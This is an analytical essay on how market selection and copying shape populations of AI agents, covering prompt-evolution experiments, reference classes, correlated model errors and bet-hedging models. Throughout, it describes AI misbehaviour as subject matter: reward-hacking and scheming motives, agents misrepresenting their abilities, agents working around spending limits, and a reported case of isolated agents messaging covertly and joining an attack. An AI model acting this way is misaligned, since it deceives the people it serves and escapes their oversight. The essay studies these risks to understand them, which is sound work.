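Neander seems right that selection can explain how new kinds of agent arise. That doesn't refute Sober's claim about individuals, and according to Birch, Sober's side can accept that selection explains the origin of a type of trait. Sober later argued that if selection had favoured the opposite trait, the organism still would not have had it. The organism would either never have existed or have been just as it is now.

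Birch thinks this test for what counts as an explanation is too strict. Suppose someone can't get from London to Paris by train because leaves are blocking the track at one end and the drivers are on strike at the other. Fixing either problem alone would not have got the traveller to Paris, but a good explanation mentions both. Similarly, selection against a trait can help explain why an individual lacks it, even if that individual would still have lacked it without the selection.

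Sober's argument also fits software less well than it fits animals, because a developer can give an existing agent a new policy. If customers complain about bills and the developer retrains agent 412 to buy less, market pressure has changed that agent, though indirectly, through the developer. In the Price equation, this counts as change within a lineage.

We can sometimes predict a trait in an individual without being able to explain it. Even if the classroom's entry test doesn't explain why a given child can read, we can infer that the child can read from a pass on a reliable test. Likewise, if a market quickly eliminates every frugal agent and agent 412 has been working there for a year, we can be confident that agent 412 is acquisitive without knowing how it became so. This inference depends on thorough elimination. If the market only copied acquisitive agents a little more often than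 frugal ones, we couldn't be that confident about agent 412.

### Evolving prompts in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues built two markets in which language-model agents evolved in opposite directions, and they recorded both the trend and what each agent did. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task.

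Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. The markets differed in what they charged for:

- In the *accuracy* market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
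- In the *token* market, each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers removed it. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction did not mention the market. The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and did not know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt.

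The rules were harsh. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the starting average, would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a *neutral* condition with no payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This condition shows what repeated rewriting does without selection. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

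| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Token market | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which never penalised wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Across all 1,751 agents, an agent's average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about the same within each condition.

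Markets with longer answers were more accurate, and so were agents with longer answers, so the group and individual patterns agree here, unlike in Robinson's census data. The researchers know this because they recorded each agent's answers. The three pairs of averages in the final round would have looked the same if the individual correlation had been zero or negative.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, although the condition's changes were not statistically significant with only ten runs. One possible reason for the rise is that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. An analyst who saw only that accurate agents were becoming more common therefore could not conclude that they were leaving more copies. After comparing each market with the neutral condition, Pilgrim and colleagues attributed three of the four market changes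 to selection. The exception was the rise in token use in the accuracy market, because 443 tokens was not significantly more than the neutral condition's 383.

The experiment also shows that a population can change without its members changing. An agent kept the same prompt for as long as it survived, and it couldn't learn from one round to the next. The fall from 37% to 10% happened because agents with terse prompts replaced agents with wordier prompts. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

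The same kind of trend can come from changes in individual agents when they can learn. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their design with a bidding contest by Ying and colleagues, in which agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. Those agents increasingly misrepresented their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Knowing only that deception is rising in either kind of market would not show whether honest agents are becoming deceptive or losing their places to deceptive ones.

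The prompts also support Neander's point. Each rewrite started from a successful agent's prompt, so later variants built on what earlier rounds had selected. The original prompt only described an assistant for answering arithmetic questions. By the end, prompts in the token market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and one in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

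The market was small and artificial, with one model and one kind of task, and the agents did not trade or communicate. The researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The results show that market selection can change how language model agents behave, even in ways that nobody priced, but they do not show how often this happens in real markets. They also concern accuracy and tokens, not resource acquisition.

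### When a frequency gives a probability

We can use the results of the token and accuracy markets to make predictions about a single agent. If we pick one of the final agents at random and know nothing else about it, the probability that it answered the last problem correctly is 10% in the token market and 94% in the accuracy market. These individual-level predictions are sound because each agent is equally likely to be picked.

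A population average leaves out part of an agent's behaviour. An accuracy of 10% could mean that every agent is right one time in ten, or that one agent in ten is always right. In both cases, a randomly chosen agent has a 10% chance of getting one answer right. But its chance of getting two in a row right is 1% in the first case, if its answers are independent, and 10% in the second. This difference matters to an owner who plans to keep the agent for a year.

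If the share of acquisitive agents has risen, an agent picked at random after the rise is more likely to be acquisitive than one picked before it. To say how likely, we need the current share, because a share that has doubled may have gone from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

The probability also depends on what else we know about the agent. In the two-market example, half of the 200 agents are acquisitive, so the probability for a random agent is 50%. If we learn that it works in market A, the probability rises to 60%. If we learn just that it has 40 units of credit, the probability stays at 50%, because the only agents with that amount are 60 acquisitive agents in market A and 60 frugal agents in market B. If we learn both facts, we can be certain it is acquisitive.

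People rarely encounter an agent by random selection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are acquisitive, and a regulator is examining agent 412 because someone complained about a bill. If 40% of acquisitive agents and 5% of frugal ones attract such complaints, then 40 acquisitive agents and 45 frugal ones will do so. The probability that agent 412 is acquisitive is therefore 40/85, or about 47%, compared with 10% for an agent chosen at random. The regulator still needs the population figure to calculate this, and might wrongly treat a complaint as near-proof if they ignored it.

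#### Nearly universal traits

If a variant has almost taken over a population, we can predict whether an agent has it while knowing less about how we came across that agent. Suppose 980 of 1,000 agents are acquisitive and the other 20 are frugal. Any group of 100 then contains at least 80 acquisitive agents, however the group was chosen. So if agent 412 is picked at random from such a group, the probability that it is acquisitive is at least 80%.

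The guarantee does not hold for small groups. A cautious bank might run just 20 agents, having chosen all of the frugal ones. If agent 412 works for that bank, the 98% figure for the whole population does not help predict what it will do.

We can also infer the most about individuals from totals when a trait is nearly universal, which reduces Robinson's problem. If 60 of 100 agents are acquisitive and 70 finish early, anywhere from 30 to 60 acquisitive agents could finish early. If 98 are acquisitive and 70 finish early, the number must be between 68 and 70.

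#### Choosing the right comparison group

A *reference class* is the group whose frequency we use to estimate a probability. Agent 412 belongs to many such groups, and their rates of overreaching may differ. Perhaps 10% of all agents overreach on a typical task, 30% of those that handle shipping do, and 2% of those built on the same model as agent 412 do. Each figure is accurate for its group, but the best one to use is the rate among agents that match agent 412 in whatever affects overreaching, which probably includes its model, instructions, tools and type of work.

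The more closely we match other agents to agent 412, the fewer we usually have to compare it with. If only three agents match it in every respect we can think of, and one of them overreaches, that is poor evidence that agent 412 has a one in three chance of overreaching. Fifty agents with the same model and prompt are also not 50 independent tests of what different agents do. Pilgrim and colleagues handled this by treating each run, not each agent, as a separate data point, since agents within a run inherited much of their behaviour from the same ancestors.

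An individual's surroundings can matter as much as their own characteristics. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues reanalysed the 1930 census in *Revisiting Robinson* (2009) and found that the mix of races and birthplaces in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. States with Jim Crow laws that segregated education had higher illiteracy, and the effect was strongest for Black residents. After the researchers accounted for differences between states, the individual-level links between illiteracy and race or birthplace became considerably weaker. Besides the ecological fallacy, they warn of an "individualistic fallacy", the mistake of studying individuals as if their surroundings made no difference.

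An agent's surroundings include the customer's spending rules and whoever checks the bills, so a record from companies that approve each purchase gives a poor estimate of what an agent that can buy freely will do. The task can matter too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cared about exploiting its grader when writing code but behaved well in ordinary chat. A software company would have learned very little from the model's safety record in chat about how it would behave when writing code.

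### Why a frequency doesn't reveal an aim

The agents in the token market used fewer and fewer tokens, but they weren't trying to save money, because they had no information that tokens cost anything. Many of the late prompts included instructions to keep quiet, which the model followed. Pilgrim and colleagues note that cheap but useless answers resemble what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

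That conclusion comes from the design of the experiment. Token use could fall in the same way in a real market whose agents had read the price list and wanted to stay in business, so we can't tell from the trend which market we are looking at.

A similar problem arises within training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three families of motives that can all lead to the behaviour that training rewards most:

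- *Fitness-seekers* want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour, or want something that closely leads to this, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something further off, such as a large number of paperclips in the distant future, and seek influence because it will help them get it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward, such as passing tests and flattering users.

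Redwood Research treats schemers, reward-seekers and kludges as central examples, not a complete list. A schemer and a reward-seeker might both exploit a faulty test during training because both want the high score. After deployment, the schemer may try to gain long-term power, the reward-seeker may keep pursuing whatever earns approval, and a kludge may do neither.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that when people see a model exploit its tests, they often don't distinguish between a model that wants reward itself and one with a set of habits that suited its training. The difference matters most as the model becomes more capable. A model that wants reward may find creative new ways to get it, whereas one with such habits is less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

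Suppose agent 412 and most of its competitors overreach. Agent 412 may have learned that extra computing power helps it finish on time, it may want resources for some later purpose, or it may be following an instruction in its prompt to always request the largest server. Its purchases could be identical in all three cases. If the customer then sets a strict spending limit, an agent that wants to finish on time might start skipping checks on its work. One that wants resources for later might look for a way around the limit, and one following the instruction might request the largest server it can still afford.

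We can learn something about agents' aims from how often they overreach. If most agents overreach even when the cost is plain to them, they are probably not trying above all to save their customers' money. A common behaviour is evidence against motives that would have led to a different one. But if several motives would lead to the same behaviour in every situation we observe, watching more agents in those situations can't help us tell the motives apart.

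A better approach is to create a situation in which the motives lead to different choices. One proposal is for developers to credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence after deployment should refuse, to avoid exposing itself. But a well-intentioned model should also refuse, so a refusal would not rule out influence-seeking, the motive that worries people most.

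Aims may also change after testing. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment, especially if AI systems gain better memory and ways to communicate with one another. Agent 412 could then come to want something new without any change in its purchases or its place in the market statistics.

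## Can one system's disposition tell us where the population will go?

Suppose a developer tests agent 412 and finds that it buys more computing power than its tasks need whenever it gets the chance. Concluding that agents like it will become common could be an example of the *fallacy of composition*, which is inferring a fact about the whole from a fact about its parts. For example, every brick in a wall may weigh less than three kilograms, but the wall will weigh far more. Such inferences are sometimes correct, as when we infer that a wall made entirely of red bricks is red.

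Social scientists call a related mistake the *atomistic fallacy*. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* defines it as assuming that a relationship found among individuals also holds among groups. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, give an example. Almost all studies that compare people at a single time find that tuberculosis is associated with poverty, but when poverty rose rapidly in the United States and Europe in the 1930s, deaths from tuberculosis did not rise.

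### What the inference needs

To get from "this agent tends to gather resources" to "such agents will become common", we need three more premises:

1. Copies of the agent inherit the disposition.
2. The disposition raises the number of copies the agent leaves.
3. The agent and its copies meet opportunities to act on it.

An agent's copies won't inherit its disposition if that disposition comes from something operators don't copy. Suppose agent 412 overreaches on 80% of tasks because of notes it saved while working for a careless customer, and the other 999 agents overreach on 10%. Its copies start without the notes, so they also overreach on 10% of tasks. Replacing 500 of the other agents with copies of agent 412 would not change the population average. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that how faithfully a policy passes from one generation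 to the next is a design choice.

Habits can also pass to a different model through *distillation*, or training on another model's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose when a task doesn't require a particular one. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of this measure, a closer match than Anthropic's other models. If distillation explains the match, Claude's habits became more common without Anthropic running more copies of Claude.

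Agents can also pick up habits from their surroundings. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) tracks 17 writing conventions, such as whether to write "#4" or "R4". Agents mostly followed the page they were writing on, so each page became fairly consistent, but conventions differed between pages. An agent that saw only "#4" on its page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, apparently from its own habit. Testing one agent on a blank page would have predicted poorly what the population wrote.

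The premise about copies fails if gathering resources leaves less room for other agents. Suppose two companies each have 120 servers and run as many agents as will fit. If a frugal agent uses one server and an acquisitive agent uses three, one company can run 120 frugal agents, but the other can run only 40 acquisitive ones. Unless each acquisitive agent earns enough to pay for its extra servers, its disposition makes agents like it less common.

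Agents have no opportunity to overreach if operators give each one a single server and no purchasing account. Even if all 1,000 agents were copies of agent 412, none would overreach. The disposition would also not affect how many times an agent was copied, because it would not change the agent's work.

These premises can also be partly true. Suppose overreaching gives an agent 50% more copies, but only one in five acquisitive agents gets the chance to overreach in any cycle. Acquisitive agents then average 10% more copies. They would need 24 cycles to grow from a tenth of the population to a majority, instead of the six they would need if all of them had the chance every cycle.

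### At least one in 10,000

With enough chances, at least one system is likely to gather resources even if the disposition to do so doesn't spread. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance this month of taking over servers that belong to someone else. If the agents are independent, the chance that none of them does it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.995%.

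The agents' chances don't have to be equal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, where p₁ is the first agent's chance, p₂ is the second's, and so on:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If all 10,000 agents are copies that always decide alike, they effectively make one decision. The chance that at least one agent takes the servers stays at 0.1%, but if one does, they all do at once.

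Copies with the same parameters can have the same chance of doing something and still act differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Copies decide alike if the 0.1% instead describes our uncertainty about the model. For example, we might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that training gave the model a flaw that will make every copy take the servers. There are also cases between these two.

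| What each agent's 0.1% chance comes from | Chance that at least one acts | Number acting if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy chooses at random, independently | 99.995% | about 10 |
| A 1% chance of a flaw that makes one copy in ten act | 1% | about 1,000 |
| A 0.1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy act | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The average number of agents that act is 10 in every row, so a forecast of the average would be the same for frequent small incidents as for a rare disaster.

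The difference also affects testing. If each copy acts at random 0.1% of the time, 1,000 test runs have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour. A flaw that makes one copy in ten act would almost certainly show up within 50 runs, and one that makes every copy act would show up in the first run. So the disasters are easier to catch in testing than the isolated incidents, as long as the test recreates the situation that triggers the flaw.

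Developers can't run tests as large as a real deployment, so Jones and colleagues tried to forecast rare behaviour from smaller samples. For each prompt, they measured how likely a model was to show a behaviour. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a logarithmic scale and extended it to estimate the highest probability among many more prompts. In one experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

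Results from between 100 and 1,000 sets of instructions were used to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.05, but by 0.14 for questions on which the model had favoured the safe answer throughout the small sample. Those are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. This is a reasonable way to use tests of one model to predict what many copies of it will do, but it assumes that the instructions in use resemble the ones in the test. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does with a real purchasing account.

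### How alike are copies of one model?

Copies of a model that looks safe don't always behave safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, such as asking for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When its words were selected partly at random and it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The same change raised the figure for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

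An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it had wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have appeared to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least with Olmo's answers.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 ordinary office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Runs of the same model on the same task scored 0.87 for similarity in which tools they used and in what order, where 1 means identical. They scored 0.69 for the details they entered into those tools, which fell to 0.52 when the task was ambiguous. If purchases follow the same pattern, copies of agent 412 will mostly agree about whether to order servers and disagree more about how many.

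Copies of a model differ partly because they reason their way to different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied this with three kinds of problem, including Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For each case, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked it for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in its answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. But answers given after one piece usually helped to predict decisions made after another, so the copies' opinions were related.

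This suggests that the way operators copy an agent matters. If they start 100 fresh copies of agent 412, some may reason their way to a large purchase and others may not. If they duplicate it halfway through a task, after it has already reasoned that it needs more servers, the copies are more likely to make the same choice.

Agents that communicate may act together without all doing the same thing. The research organisation METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

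This evidence makes both extremes in the calculation look unrealistic. But we can't tell from it where agent 412 and its copies would fall between them, because none of the experiments measured how often copies overreach at the same time.

### How alike are different models?

Operators could try to reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using several models. Suppose ten models run 1,000 copies each, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies act. The chance that at least one model has the flaw is about 1%, compared with 0.1% if a single model ran all 10,000 copies, but the flaw would probably affect only 1,000 agents. A failure of all 10,000 would be much less likely than with a single model.

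The models may not be independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

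Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such results depend on how similar we should expect independent models to be. If two independent models each get half of the same questions right, we might expect them to be both right or both wrong on half of the questions. But if half of the questions are very easy and the rest are very hard, the models will match on nearly all of them. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the extra similarity disappeared, and in some cases the models were slightly less similar than expected.

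They also show why this is inconclusive. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. They found almost no extra similarity among OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the full set of models was independent or so similar that the method could not detect it.

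The cause of the agents' similar behavior matters less for predicting how many will act at once than for choosing a remedy. If a situation leads every model to acquire resources, many agents will do so at the same time, whether the cause is the situation or the models' training. But a customer who adds a second, less similar model gains some protection from a flaw in the first, and none from a situation that would lead any model to acquire resources.

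### Counting agents or counting resources

Selection arguments usually predict how many acquisitive agents there will be, but their number is a poor guide to how much they control. Suppose 1,000 agents start with one unit of computing power each. One is acquisitive and increases its holdings by 50% each cycle, while the others stay at one unit.

| Cycles completed | Units held by the acquisitive agent | Its share of all units |
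|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 130 | 11.5% |
| 17 | 985 | 49.7% |
| 18 | 1,478 | 59.7% |
| 24 | 16,834 | 94.4% |

By the 18th cycle, one agent holds more than half of all resources. Acquisitive agents are still 0.1% of the population, so a regulator who tracked only their number would see no change. That one agent has produced the outcome people fear from selection, without being copied. Conversely, 900 of 1,000 agents could be acquisitive and still control very little, if each bought only slightly more than it needed.

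In this example the new units come from outside the population. If there were only 1,000 units and the acquisitive agent took them from the others, it would hold more than half by the 16th cycle. Both versions assume that the agent grows quickly and that nothing interrupts its growth, such as rivals defending what they have. If it grew by 5% per cycle instead of 50%, with new units again coming from outside, it would need 142 cycles to hold a majority.

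The arithmetic is the same as for a lone acquisitive agent that leaves 1.5 copies per cycle, except that we count units instead of copies. Lo and Zhao's model removes the difference by defining one AI "instance" as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. If our units were that size, the agent with 1,478 units would count as 1,478 instances, and acquisitive instances would have become the majority.

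This is a sensible way to measure how much computing power acquisitive policies control, but it can mislead us about the chance that at least one agent will act. An agent with 1,478 units may still make one decision rather than 1,478 independent ones. Lo and Zhao assume for most of their analysis that instances choose independently, which they acknowledge is only an approximation when several instances form a larger system that acts as one. The assumption matters especially when a shock hits every copy at once.

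### When one model is most of the population

We can infer the most about a population from one system when nearly every member is a copy of it. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 agents run on the same model, with the same instructions, tools and kind of work, and tests show that they overreach on 22.4% of tasks. If every agent does the same number of tasks, the population's average is between 21.3% and 26.3%, whatever the other 50 agents do. The average stays close to the rate for the copies because a rate, unlike a total, doesn't grow as agents are added. But we can't infer from this average how much the other 50 agents own.

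A test result may not hold for systems given different instructions. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If customers write their own instructions, a developer has to test a representative sample of them before applying the result to the population.

One model's dominance can also make a change predictable. Suppose the developer plans to replace the model in all 950 agents next month, and tests show that the new version overreaches on 40% of tasks. If the agents' work stays the same and the tests are representative, the population average will jump to between 38% and 43% on the day of the release. The developer doesn't need to know whether overreaching helps an agent get copied, because the release plan determines how many agents will run the new version.

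## When does selection favour a strategy that is not the best bet for any individual?

When most agents run on one model, a single event can determine how many of them survive to the next cycle. The earlier calculation of how acquisitive agents spread left out luck by giving each kind of agent a fixed copying rate. If luck varies from cycle to cycle and affects every copy at once, the strategy that leaves an agent the most copies on average may die out.

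Selection can favour such a strategy because populations grow by multiplication. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) compares a strategy that always yields 3 offspring with one that yields 2 or 4 with equal probability. Both average 3, but over two generations the first multiplies the population by 3 × 3 = 9, while the second multiplies it by only 4 × 2 = 8 if one generation is good and the other bad.

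### Acquisitive agents and a shared audit

Suppose each cycle has a 20% chance of a scandal about overspending. When one breaks, operators check every bill and retire all the agents that acted acquisitively in that cycle. In other cycles nobody checks. An acquisitive agent leaves 2 copies with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2, which is 1.6 on average. A frugal agent always leaves 1. If we wanted to maximise the average number of copies one particular agent leaves, we would make it acquisitive.

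But a lineage whose agents all act acquisitively loses every one of them in the first scandal, so its chance of surviving 20 cycles is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If it starts with 100 agents, its average size after 20 cycles is about 1.2 million, but that average comes entirely from the 1% of histories without a scandal, in which the lineage grows to 105 million agents.

In Brennan and Lo's model, copies inherit a probability, f, of choosing one action over the other. Each agent chooses independently, and the same random state then applies to them all. In a large lineage, a fraction f of the agents will act acquisitively in any cycle. With our numbers, a good cycle multiplies the lineage by 2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f, and a bad one multiplies it by 1 − f. To find the long-run growth rate we average the logarithms of these factors, because logarithms turn multiplication over many cycles into addition:

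Average log growth = 0.8 log(1 + f) + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is largest when 0.8/(1 + f) = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6.

| Chance that each agent acts acquisitively | Average copies per agent | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 40% | 1.24 | 18% |
| 60% | 1.36 | 21% |
| 80% | 1.48 | 16% |
| 95% | 1.57 | −6% |
| 100% | 1.60 | dies out |

The fastest-growing lineage is 60% acquisitive. Over 20 cycles with four scandals, it grows from 100 agents to about 4,700. Each of its agents leaves 1.36 copies on average, but would leave 1.6 if it always acted acquisitively. As in other selection arguments, the agents need no motive to spread. Lineages with other values of f end up as a smaller share of the population.

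The mixture has to be part of the policy that agents inherit. If 600 agents always acted acquisitively, 400 always acted frugally, and each passed on its fixed habit, the first scandal would remove all 600, and the 400 survivors would have only frugal copies. In the winning lineage, an agent that happened to act frugally in the bad cycle can still have copies that act acquisitively in the next one.

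The winning share, f, falls as scandals become more frequent. It is 60% when the chance of a scandal in each cycle is 20%, 40% when the chance is 30%, and zero when the chance is 50%. So even an audit that catches every offender may leave a good deal of overreaching in the population if it happens too rarely.

An observer could easily misjudge which lineage will win, even after many generations of data. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, where their young survive only in sunshine, or on a plateau, where they survive only in rain. The chance of sunshine was 75%, and successful parents had three offspring. By generation 13, the lineage that always chose the valley had grown from 10 animals to 15.9 million, about 500 times as many as the lineage that chose it 75% of the time. It rained in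 generation 14, and the lineage that always chose the valley died out. By generation 25, the other lineage had 174 million members.

Selection separates lineages much more slowly when their mixtures are similar. For the case in which the wrong action leaves no copies, Lo and Zhao prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that, close to the best mixture, the growth a lineage loses rises roughly with the square of its distance from that mixture. Our example behaves in much the same way. If lineages that are 40%, 50% and 60% acquisitive start at the same size, then after 100 cycles the 50% lineage will typically be half as large as the 60% one, and the 40% lineage about 8% as large as the 60% one. We should therefore expect a range of mixtures near 60% to persist for a long time.

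### Independent luck and identical choices

Mixing is an advantage only because the scandal affects every agent at once. Suppose instead that each agent independently faces a 20% chance of an audit. Acting acquisitively still leaves 1.6 copies on average, but now about a fifth of a large acquisitive lineage disappears in each cycle while the rest doubles, so the lineage grows steadily by 60% per cycle. Selection then favours the behaviour that is best for the individual, as Brennan and Lo prove for independent risks in general.

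In an intermediate case, where a random half of cycles apply one outcome to every agent and the other half give each agent its own, the winning lineage is about 77% acquisitive. A developer who knew only that an agent faces a 20% risk of an audit could not tell whether selection favours a lineage that is 60%, 77% or 100% acquisitive.

Mixing also works only if the copies make different choices. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all the copies in a lineage take the same action in each cycle. If all the copies in our lineage act acquisitively together in 60% of cycles, the lineage has a 12% chance of dying out in each cycle and about an 8% chance of surviving 20 cycles. Any lineage with f above zero eventually dies out, so selection favours the wholly frugal lineage. Acting acquisitively 60% of the time is the winning policy only when the copies choose separately, but a test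 of one agent would find the same 60% chance in either case.

Frugality's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a scandal leaves no acquisitive agents. Four good cycles multiply an acquisitive lineage by 16, so it can lose fifteen-sixteenths of its agents in the fifth and still be as large as when it started. If all copies must act alike, a wholly acquisitive lineage therefore outgrows a wholly frugal one when more than one in 16 of its agents survives each scandal. If copies can choose separately, mixing remains best until a third of the acquisitive agents survive. Above that, the wholly acquisitive lineage does best.

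### Gamblers, seeds and firms

Gamblers know this calculation as the *Kelly criterion*, a rule from 1956 for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.8 and loses it otherwise. Staking everything each time maximises expected winnings but almost certainly leads to ruin. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes 60% each time, which multiplies the bankroll by 1.6 after a win and 0.4 after a loss, the same factors as for our winning lineage. The money the gambler holds back corresponds to the lineage's frugal agents.

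Brennan and Lo cite Paul Samuelson's argument that, as advice to investors, the rule suits only people for whom each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. This objection is weaker for a lineage, because we are predicting which lineage will become the largest, not recommending the mixture to anybody.

Biologists call the same pattern *bet hedging*. A desert plant whose seeds all sprout after the first rain will lose them all if a drought follows. If some seeds stay dormant, the plant has fewer seedlings in a good year but still has seeds left after a bad one. Dormancy may be a poor bet for an individual seed, which might die in the soil, but it can still spread because it helps the lineage survive droughts.

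Economists have made a related argument about companies. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make a profit, whether through planning or luck. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose the resources they need to grow.

In the Kelly example, a firm that stakes all its capital on the 80% bet every year maximises its expected profit, but it is more likely than not to go bankrupt within four years. A firm that stakes 60% has a lower expected profit but will almost certainly outgrow the first firm eventually. Competition can therefore eliminate firms that maximise expected profit, and Friedman's conclusion holds here only if "returns" means long-run growth.

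Firms may also survive through luck, as Alchian argued. If 1,000 firms staked everything each year and their luck was independent, about 12 would still exist after 20 years, each roughly a million times its original size. Someone who studied only the largest firms would conclude that staking everything is a good strategy.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examine the *market selection hypothesis*, a version of the argument in which markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. They find that it depends on whether markets are *complete*, meaning that traders can insure against every possible event. In complete markets, traders' survival depends only on their beliefs and how much they value the future compared with the present. Among equally patient traders, the market favours those who learn from evidence and don't rule out the truth at the start.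 When some kinds of insurance are missing, what traders want from their money can also affect who survives, and the hypothesis fails.

Even if competition eliminates many AI systems, we can't assume that the remaining ones will have the most accurate beliefs or earn the most for their owners on average. Whether they do depends partly on how the systems can protect themselves against shared losses.

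### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao show how helping people could act as insurance for copies of an AI model, which can't buy a contract that pays them in new copies after a shared failure. In their model, a copy can either spend some of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or put everything into making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour. This isn't quite the distinction between frugal and acquisitive, since a copy could reinvest everything it earned without gathering more than its task needed.

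Helping reduces the number of new copies by a fraction c in a normal cycle. With probability p, a cycle instead brings a shock that hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in shared parameters or a power failure, after which the copies need restoring. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, h, expressed as a fraction of what people can do for it.

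If people give no extra rewards in normal cycles, and s is above 1/2, the aligned share that selection favours is:

Aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, no copies help, and if it is above 1, all of them do. The p/c term is the value of helping as insurance. The next term subtracts for restoration that mistakenly reaches self-directed copies, and the last subtracts for the lineage's ability to manage without people.

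Suppose shocks come in 5% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's growth.

| Accuracy of people's help (s) | AI's own ability to restore itself (h) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% |
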